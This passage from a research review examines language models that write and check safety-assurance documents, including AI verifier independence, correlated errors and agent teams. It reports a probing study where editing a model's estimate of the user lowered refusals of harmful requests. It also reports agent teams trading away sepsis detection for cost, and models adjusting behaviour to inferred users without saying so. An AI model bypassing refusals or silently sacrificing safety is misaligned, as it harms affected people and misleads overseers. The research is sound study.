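Earlier researchers had used GPT models to draft assurance cases and to look for arguments that might defeat them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, instead used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases that people had written. Each model reviewed four cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. With four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

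Each model received the argument as structured text, along with an explanation of the notation and one criterion, such as whether the premises were strong enough to support the conclusion. Some prompts added step-by-step instructions or an example review. The models received no description of the people who wrote the case or the authority that would assess it.

The models rated each case from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors), and their averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. But they agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict. Agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This measure counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, so it may exaggerate the differences. Still, a company that screened its safety cases with one of these models might get a different verdict from another.

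The written comments were more useful than the ratings. In the safety case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 identified an unsupported claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose. One researcher scored how informative each review was, with 1 as the best score. Reviews produced with step-by-step instructions averaged between 1.1 and 2.1, and the others between 2.7 and 3.7. The models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist and missed duplicate labels, which an ordinary program could have found by comparing text.

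A model can therefore find a gap in an argument without information about the argument's author. But like an assessor who sees only the records, it cannot verify the evidence from the argument alone.

Yu and colleagues also mention that people who write assurance cases sometimes assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, which confuses the reviewers. As with manuals for technicians, knowing the reader's role is usually enough to avoid this, so a company could tell the model writing the case that the assessor has not seen the sensor's design documents.

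### The missing test of organizational information

No published experiment appears to vary the organizational information that a model receives, or to measure how well a model writes a safety plan or a table of responsibilities. *A Blueprint for AI-Driven Software Quality* (2025) suggests using language models to draft quality policies and objectives, but does not test this.

*HADA* (2025) includes a responsibility table for an AI tool for loan decisions. The table lists eight activities, from setting goals to auditing the results, and shows who does each one, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform. People wrote the table, and *HADA* notes that both the roles and the assignments depend on the organization. A language model without a record of the organization's staff could produce only a plausible template.

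Researchers could start to fill this gap cheaply with an existing model. They could invent a company and ask the model for a review plan under four conditions:

- The model receives only the technical files.
- It also receives a correct table of staff, departments and managers.
- It receives the same table with the departments shuffled.
- It receives the correct table and a description of the assessor's preferences.

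A program could then check each plan against the independence rules. If the model assigned reviewers according to the shuffled departments, that would show it was using the record rather than guessing from job titles. If the description of the assessor changed a plan's wording but not the number of rules it met, the description would be helping the model persuade the assessor but not comply with the rules.

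Outside such an experiment, the record itself may be unreliable. In *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026), project managers described uncertainty about who had written artifacts and who was responsible for them. One said that the origin of generated artifacts and the degree of dependence on models "are not always transparent". A staff table may name engineer A as the author of a function that a model mostly wrote, and a generator using that table would repeat the error.

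### What models represent about their users

A company can control what it puts in the prompt, but a language model also contains information from its training. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If a probe can predict a user's age from those numbers, the model may represent the user's age.

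Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could identify users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on hundreds of short introductions containing stereotyped cues about the user. They noticed that models sometimes did not mention a user's age even when their answers showed that they had retained it. The text a model writes may therefore be a poor guide to what it has inferred about people.

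In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 results using a classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversation and had no access to the language model's internal states. It was 92 to 98 percent accurate, about as good as the probes. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of the user.

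In other experiments, probes did outperform text-only classifiers. In one test of whether models represent truth, researchers trained probes on statements about which number is larger and tested them on Spanish translations. The probes were 97 percent accurate, while a text-only classifier was 49 percent accurate.

Real conversations reveal less about users than role-plays do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) prompted the model Kimi to infer people's attributes from 7,481 conversations. Kimi was right about gender 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for always choosing the most common answer. It was right about education 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for the same baseline. Probes on two other models, Gemma and Llama, generally beat that baseline in some of the later stages of processing. But the probes were trained on labeled examples,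 so their advantage does not prove that Gemma and Llama contained more information about users than Kimi could state.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further and tested whether such representations affect what a model writes. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The method has four steps:

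1. The researchers show a model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and intent. They record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. A small added component compresses the model's internal state after the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. A second component inserts those numbers into a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the two components until the copy gives similar answers about the user.
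4. The researchers change the numbers, for example from a typical male user to a typical female user, and see whether the answers change.

This method edits the model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong. In Llama 3.1, the edits changed the answer to the intended one 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for editing the full internal state directly and 13 percent for random changes of the same size. Untargeted attributes also changed 37 percent of the time. The advantage over random changes was smaller in Qwen3.

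They also found that probes trained on explicit cues work poorly on natural conversations. On a scale that weights precision and recall equally, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on examples like those they were trained on, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on the same kind of data. This is another reason to treat the early accuracies with caution.

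The effect on behavior was clearest when Llama 3.1 received harmful requests. It normally refused 98 percent of them. When the researchers edited its representation of the user from hostile to benign and left the request unchanged, refusals fell to 62 percent. Random edits and edits to its representation of the user's gender had much weaker effects.

This is good evidence that something in the model's estimate of its user affects its answers, but the estimate may not be very detailed. Edits to intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction all pointed in nearly the same direction, so the model may have a single general measure of suspicion. More than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, so the "hostile user" direction may partly represent a dangerous request rather than a dangerous person. The comparison with gender does not rule this out.

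Choosing a different supplier may not avoid these representations. Holmov and colleagues transferred user representations between models from different developers, and the receiving model's estimate changed to match the other's in 53 to 54 percent of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 percent for a random mapping. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues, who found that leading models change their behavior according to who they infer the user is but rarely mention it.

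All these experiments concern chatbot users. A model that reads an assessor's comments on the brakes might form a similar representation of the assessor, but this would need to be tested separately. The 13 attributes also leave out those that would matter most, such as whether the assessor checks test coverage closely or tends to accept late changes.

### Why success with a general model proves little

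If a general language model wrote an excellent safety plan for the brakes and a probe showed that it represents the assessor's preferences, this would not prove that the plan required that representation. The model learned about people from its training text before anyone gave it the job. Similarly, an engineer who writes an excellent safety plan may speak French even though the plan doesn't require it.

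Researchers could try removing the representation. If the model's plans then became worse, either the model had been using the representation or the removal had damaged something else. This would not show that the task requires the representation, because another system might write an equally good plan by a different method. The theorems about world models do not show this either, because writing documents from a project's files does not meet their conditions.

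Restricting a model's prompt tests only what the model needs to be given, not what it needs to have learned in training. A general model might comply perfectly when its prompt contains only technical files and a staff table, but it could still be using its background knowledge of people to decide, for example, which risks an operator might overlook. A company would therefore be mistaken to conclude from such a result that knowledge of people was unnecessary.

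### A comparison that could answer the question

In a better experiment, researchers would train a generator on text that excludes ordinary writing about people, give it only the technical files and an organizational record, and check whether its documents complied. They would compare it with a general language model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text and given the same files. Otherwise the general model might do better just because it was larger.

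The training data would be the hardest part. Researchers could use source code, proofs, circuit descriptions and technical specifications, along with simple English sentences generated from databases. They would have to remove novels, news, social media and most correspondence. Technical documents mention users and operators, and the standards describe managers and reviewers, so researchers would need to decide what to keep. They could keep statements about roles and duties, because the confined generator needs them to interpret the organizational record, but they would have to remove descriptions of how people react to pressure or persuasion.

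The researchers would then need to check that the filtering had worked. They could ask both generators to predict what people would do in simple situations, such as whether B would report a fault if A were B's boss. They could also probe the confined generator and compare the probe's performance with that of a classifier that saw only the input text, as Garg recommends. A probe that did much better than the classifier would be a warning that the generator might have a behavioural model of people, although a probe that did no better would not prove that it lacked one.

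Both generators would write documents for invented companies, so neither could have seen the answers in training. The tasks should range from trace tables and review plans to safety cases and justifications for open faults. The researchers should also plant problems, such as a missing review or a reviewer who has the same manager as the author. They would score compliance against the original records and the text of the standard. Separately, human assessors who did not know which generator wrote each document would decide whether to accept it.

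| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The generators comply equally well, and assessors accept them equally often | These documents do not require a behavioural model of people |
| They comply equally well, but assessors accept the general model's documents more often | Knowledge of people helps with clarity or persuasion |
| The confined generator does worse only on documents that concern people | Knowledge of people may help with compliance, and the failures should show where |
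| The confined generator does worse on everything, including trace tables | It lacks language or engineering skill |

A template-filling program would provide a useful third competitor, since it would show how much of the work needs no learning at all. Garg measures probes by how much of the gap they close between a simple baseline and the best possible score, and the same idea works here. If the template program met 70 percent of the requirements, the confined generator 90 percent and the general model 95 percent, the confined generator would have achieved

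(90 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 80 percent

of the general model's improvement over the template. The remaining 20 percent would deserve the closest inspection, because any need for a behavioural model would have to be in there.

Detecting small differences would take many documents. The researchers would need about 680 from each generator to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 90 percent compliance rate from an 85 percent rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. A program could check the independence rules in all of them, but people would have to judge most of the safety cases.

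A single confined generator that reliably complied would be enough to show that those documents can be written without a behavioural model of people. A generator's failure would not show that they can't, because someone might still build a better one.

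## Independence and responsibility when AI systems develop and verify software

In the braking example, engineer A wrote the function and engineer B reviewed it. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, could do both jobs. The record would still show two names, but A and B might be copies of the same model working from the same conversation. A generator would then have to represent an organization that consists partly of software.

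The standards assume that a second person will probably make different mistakes from the first. Researchers have begun to test whether this is also true of a second AI agent.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012 is a general standard for verification and validation. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) describes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** The checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where practical, and test any shared tool that might hide errors.
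- **Managerial:** A separate organization decides what to check, how and when. It can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** An organization independent of the developers controls the budget, so a project in trouble cannot take the checkers' money.

The annex, which is guidance and not a requirement, grades five common arrangements.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
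|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

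Regulations generally require the classical form of independence when an error could kill people. NASA's *SWE-141* requires all three kinds of independence for projects such as human spaceflight, and excludes any checker that belongs to a company associated with the developer. The current edition of the standard is IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025).

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the three kinds of independence to AI agents. It replaces financial independence with independence of incentives, because an agent rewarded when the project passes its tests has the same reason to overlook a fault as the agent that wrote the code. The last column of the table adds facts a company could record to check each kind.

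| Kind | What it means for an AI verifier | What the record could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | It does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts, and may use a different model | Model, version, and the files and messages each agent could read |
| Managerial | The program that runs the builder cannot start, configure or stop it | Who launched each agent, and who can change its settings |
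| Incentive | Its objective does not depend on the builder's success | Each agent's instructions and scoring rule |

Budgets may still matter, because a development team that pays for the verifier's computing time can end the checking early, much as it could with a human team.

An organizational record can hold all these facts. But comparing names is even less useful for agents than for people, because a company can give one model any number of names.

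### A fresh context and a different model

Sion and April tested technical independence with three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves, and two AI models that took no other part in the comparison wrote the others. Each service came with ten requirements and a correct reference program.

The services also came with 46 seeded faults in total. Each was a small change to the reference program, and the changed program passed a basic set of tests visible to the builder but failed a hidden set.

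The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests from the specification. A verifier using the same model then started with a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, so the code could not influence how it interpreted the requirements. It then read the code and added more tests, but could not alter the earlier ones. The builder received examples of failures but not the verifier's tests, so it could not write code just to pass them.

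Sion and April ran each service five times. They also tried each phase separately and tried GPT-5.5, which comes from another provider, as the verifier. The table gives the percentage of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

| Source of the tests | Documents and payments | Bookings | Loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
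| Same model, specification and code together | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Other provider's model, both phases | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered the hypotheses that the two-phase verifier would detect more faults than the builder's tests and that changing the provider would make a difference. The results supported both, but the other provider's model did worse. The two-phase verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and equally well on 34. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006), but it rests on the 12 faults where their results differed, none of which came from the loans service.

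The builder typically missed faults in behavior that it had programmed correctly but had not tested. For example, an app that retries a payment sends the same key again so that the service does not charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user, but one seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder's tests never detected this fault or a similar one in the documents part of the service. The two-phase verifier detected them in six of ten opportunities.

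Reading the specification before the code also exposed ambiguities. Verifiers raised at least one open question in 91 percent of these first phases. A company could pass such questions to the people responsible for the requirements before an agent guessed the answers.

Sion and April could not measure how often a verifier would stop a program with real faults, because the builder's final program passed every hidden test in all 15 runs and the verifiers had only artificial faults to find. They also compared only one pair of providers. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was less capable at this task, and it used much less text per run, about 70,000 tokens against 126,000.

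The program that ran the tests also had a defect that kept it from running tests that needed inputs supplied to them. It counted these tests as failures even on the correct reference program. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that first appeared invalid. The detection figures above exclude these tests. When Sion and April ran them properly, detection rose to 96.1 percent for the two-phase verifier and 87.0 percent for the other provider's model, and the builder's rate was almost unchanged at 85.2 percent.

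The defect would have mattered more to a company that blocked a release whenever any test failed. Such a company would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs with the two-phase verifier, and in eight after the repair. In one run, the builder correctly attributed the failure to how the tests were called and did not change its code. IEEE's advice to test shared tools would have applied, because one faulty program ran everyone's tests.

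### Errors that two checkers share

Independent people make some of the same mistakes too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile.

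Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests. Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry, not to the specification. They concluded that separate versions could be less reliable than calculations that assume independence would predict, but not that they were useless.

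Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle enclosing three points. They used the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

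Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote on the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, against 10,469 for the worst single program. Programs within each language also failed together on exactly 419 tests, so voting may have removed almost all failures except those caused by one shared fault.

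Using different models reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 percent when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, so a company probably cannot create an independent reviewer just by rewording a model's instructions.

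A different model may also be a worse one. If two checkers wrongly accept faulty items with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same faulty item is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose one checker misses 10 percent of faults and the other misses 5 percent. If their errors were independent, 0.5 percent of faults would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9 percent would, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 2.2 percent would.

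*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports those two average correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana trained probes to read from 15 models' internal states whether factual claims were true. With one type of probe, choosing a model from a different family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but with another type the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether it came from another family.

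Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An assessor could ask two AI reviewers whether the braking function accepts a particular sensor reading, and separately whether it rejects that reading. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both get the two answers the wrong way round, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent and agree.

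Evidence from other subjects supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. But a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

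These findings are compatible with the success of Sion and April's same-model verifier. Their builder had interpreted the specification correctly, so the verifier mainly had to find untested behavior rather than correct a misunderstanding. A fresh copy of the same model might find that SR-12 had no test for a pedal signal just beyond the valid limit, but both copies might misinterpret "valid range".

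A company could estimate the risk of shared errors by planting faults and counting how many both agents miss. This would measure its tools and would not require a behavioural model of people.

### Who can start the check

An agent that decides when to check its own work has little managerial independence. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO built with this problem in mind. The assistant has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. The agent can call the verifier, but developers can also run it themselves on any code, including code that people wrote.

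Nine developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. In a survey, the verifier received four of ten votes for most-used tool, and the other two tools received three each. There were no usage logs to confirm the votes, so they show that developers found a use for the verifier but are only weak evidence that they preferred it.

The verifier searches for patterns in code, and a program can satisfy the patterns without being safer. AUMOVIO's own production C code averaged 2.45 coding-rule violations per function, while generated code averaged between 1.22 and 1.80. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the generated code was better. It repeated safety checks everywhere, which reduces the number of violations the verifier reports, whereas engineers sometimes leave out a check because another part of the program already guarantees the result. In C++, where the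 rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the human-written code had the fewest violations.

Developers controlled when the check took place, but the generator had already received the verifier's rules in its prompt. Sion and April avoided this by withholding the verifier's tests.

Zinovyeva and colleagues say qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. They also advise keeping a log of prompts, model versions and analysis reports, which would give an assessor much of the technical record described above.

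### Responsibility in teams of agents

Separating roles can create a problem if no agent is responsible for the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, they had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

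Teams of agents tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But stronger models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

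The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviors, which another Claude model identified in the transcripts, statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between the two groups. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

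Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. On average across five models, teams with a safety lead produced a sepsis program that caught 26 percentage points more cases than an ordinary team's. A written safety specification without a lead added 15 points, and using both added 32. The lead alone was unreliable with two of the models, so using both was the safer choice.

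This supports the view in DO-178C that quality assurance needs authority as well as separation. It also means that roles and authority can affect how well agents work even on a team with no people. A generator that planned such a team's work would need to represent those roles as assignments and permissions, but it would not need a model of human psychology.

Sion and April do not allow an independent verifier to repair code, because it would then be checking its own work, so the safety lead could not also serve as their verifier. A company would need a safety lead to get problems fixed during development and a separate verifier to test the result. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so teams built from other models may respond differently.

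### Qualifying a language model as a tool

DO-178C allows a tool to replace a human checker for verification. The applicant must first qualify the tool, by showing that it is trustworthy for that job, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 explains what to do at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could cause.

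| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks something, and the applicant uses the result to skip other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks something, and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a language model wrote Level A code and nobody verified that code, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-1. The applicant would have to document the tool's requirements, design, code and tests about as thoroughly as those of Level A flight software. But a language model's behavior comes mainly from billions of numbers set during training. Engineers cannot trace those numbers to requirements as they would trace lines of code, so qualification at this level seems infeasible for now.

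A model that only reviewed code might need just TQL-5, where the applicant can largely treat the tool as a closed box. The applicant writes down what the tool must do, then shows that the installed tool's functions and outputs "comply with the Tool Operational Requirements", in the words of the objective quoted by EUROCAE/RTCA. Their rule that the tool's developers should not write the test cases applies only at TQL-1 and TQL-2.

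Even TQL-5 could be difficult to justify for a language model. Suppose the applicant requires it to flag at least 99.9 percent of functions that accept an out-of-range signal. To have 95 percent confidence in that rate, the applicant would need to test about

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

faulty functions without a single miss. The test functions would also have to resemble those in the real project. If the provider then replaced the model with a new version, the applicant would have to work out how much of this evidence still applied, so it would be wise to fix the version in advance.

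The alternative is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it produces. People could do the verification, or a simpler tool that is easier to qualify could. A small program that checks whether the author and reviewer are independent and a program that checks each step of a proof would both be good candidates. Under ISO 26262, which uses similar reasoning for cars, the confidence a company needs in a tool depends on whether an error in it could affect safety and on how likely the company is to prevent or catch that error.

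Qualification would not make a language model responsible for its work. It only lets an applicant rely on the tool for a stated purpose.

### What regulators and the law leave to people

Regulators have written more about AI inside products than about AI that helps to develop them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance mainly covers AI in aircraft and their operation, though one of its principles is to avoid treating AI as a person. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also covers AI in aviation products and services. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on a process standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

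ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document on functional safety and AI, covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but does not set requirements.

An applicant who uses a language model to write or check conventional flight software still has to deal with DO-178C's rules on tools and independence.

The law is clearer about who is responsible for the result. Under US aviation rules, an applicant for approval of an aircraft design must show that the design meets the requirements and provide a statement certifying that the applicant has complied with them. The applicant must be a "person", which the rules define as an individual or an organization such as a company or government body. A generator could draft the statement, but the applicant would still be the one certifying compliance.

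The rules also prohibit fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in compliance records, and they cover anyone who causes such a statement to be made. A company that knowingly let a generator invent B's review could hardly defend itself by saying that no employee typed the record.

The FAA can delegate some of its work to qualified private persons, including companies, but its designated engineering representatives are individuals. In Europe, the applicant must declare that it has demonstrated compliance, and an approved design organization must have a head and ensure that the demonstration is independently checked. The organization remains responsible for that check even if software helps with it.

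Companies mostly assign the roles in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 through appointments and contracts. If a car's brakes fail, courts will look for a manufacturer or supplier to hold liable, regardless of who or what is listed as the reviewer.

The organizational record therefore also needs to link each AI agent to the person or company it acted for. RACK's 2021 classes already provided this link for both tools and people. An assessor who followed it might discover that the same engineer had launched agents A and B, written their instructions and chosen which results to keep, even though the agents used different models and never saw each other's work.
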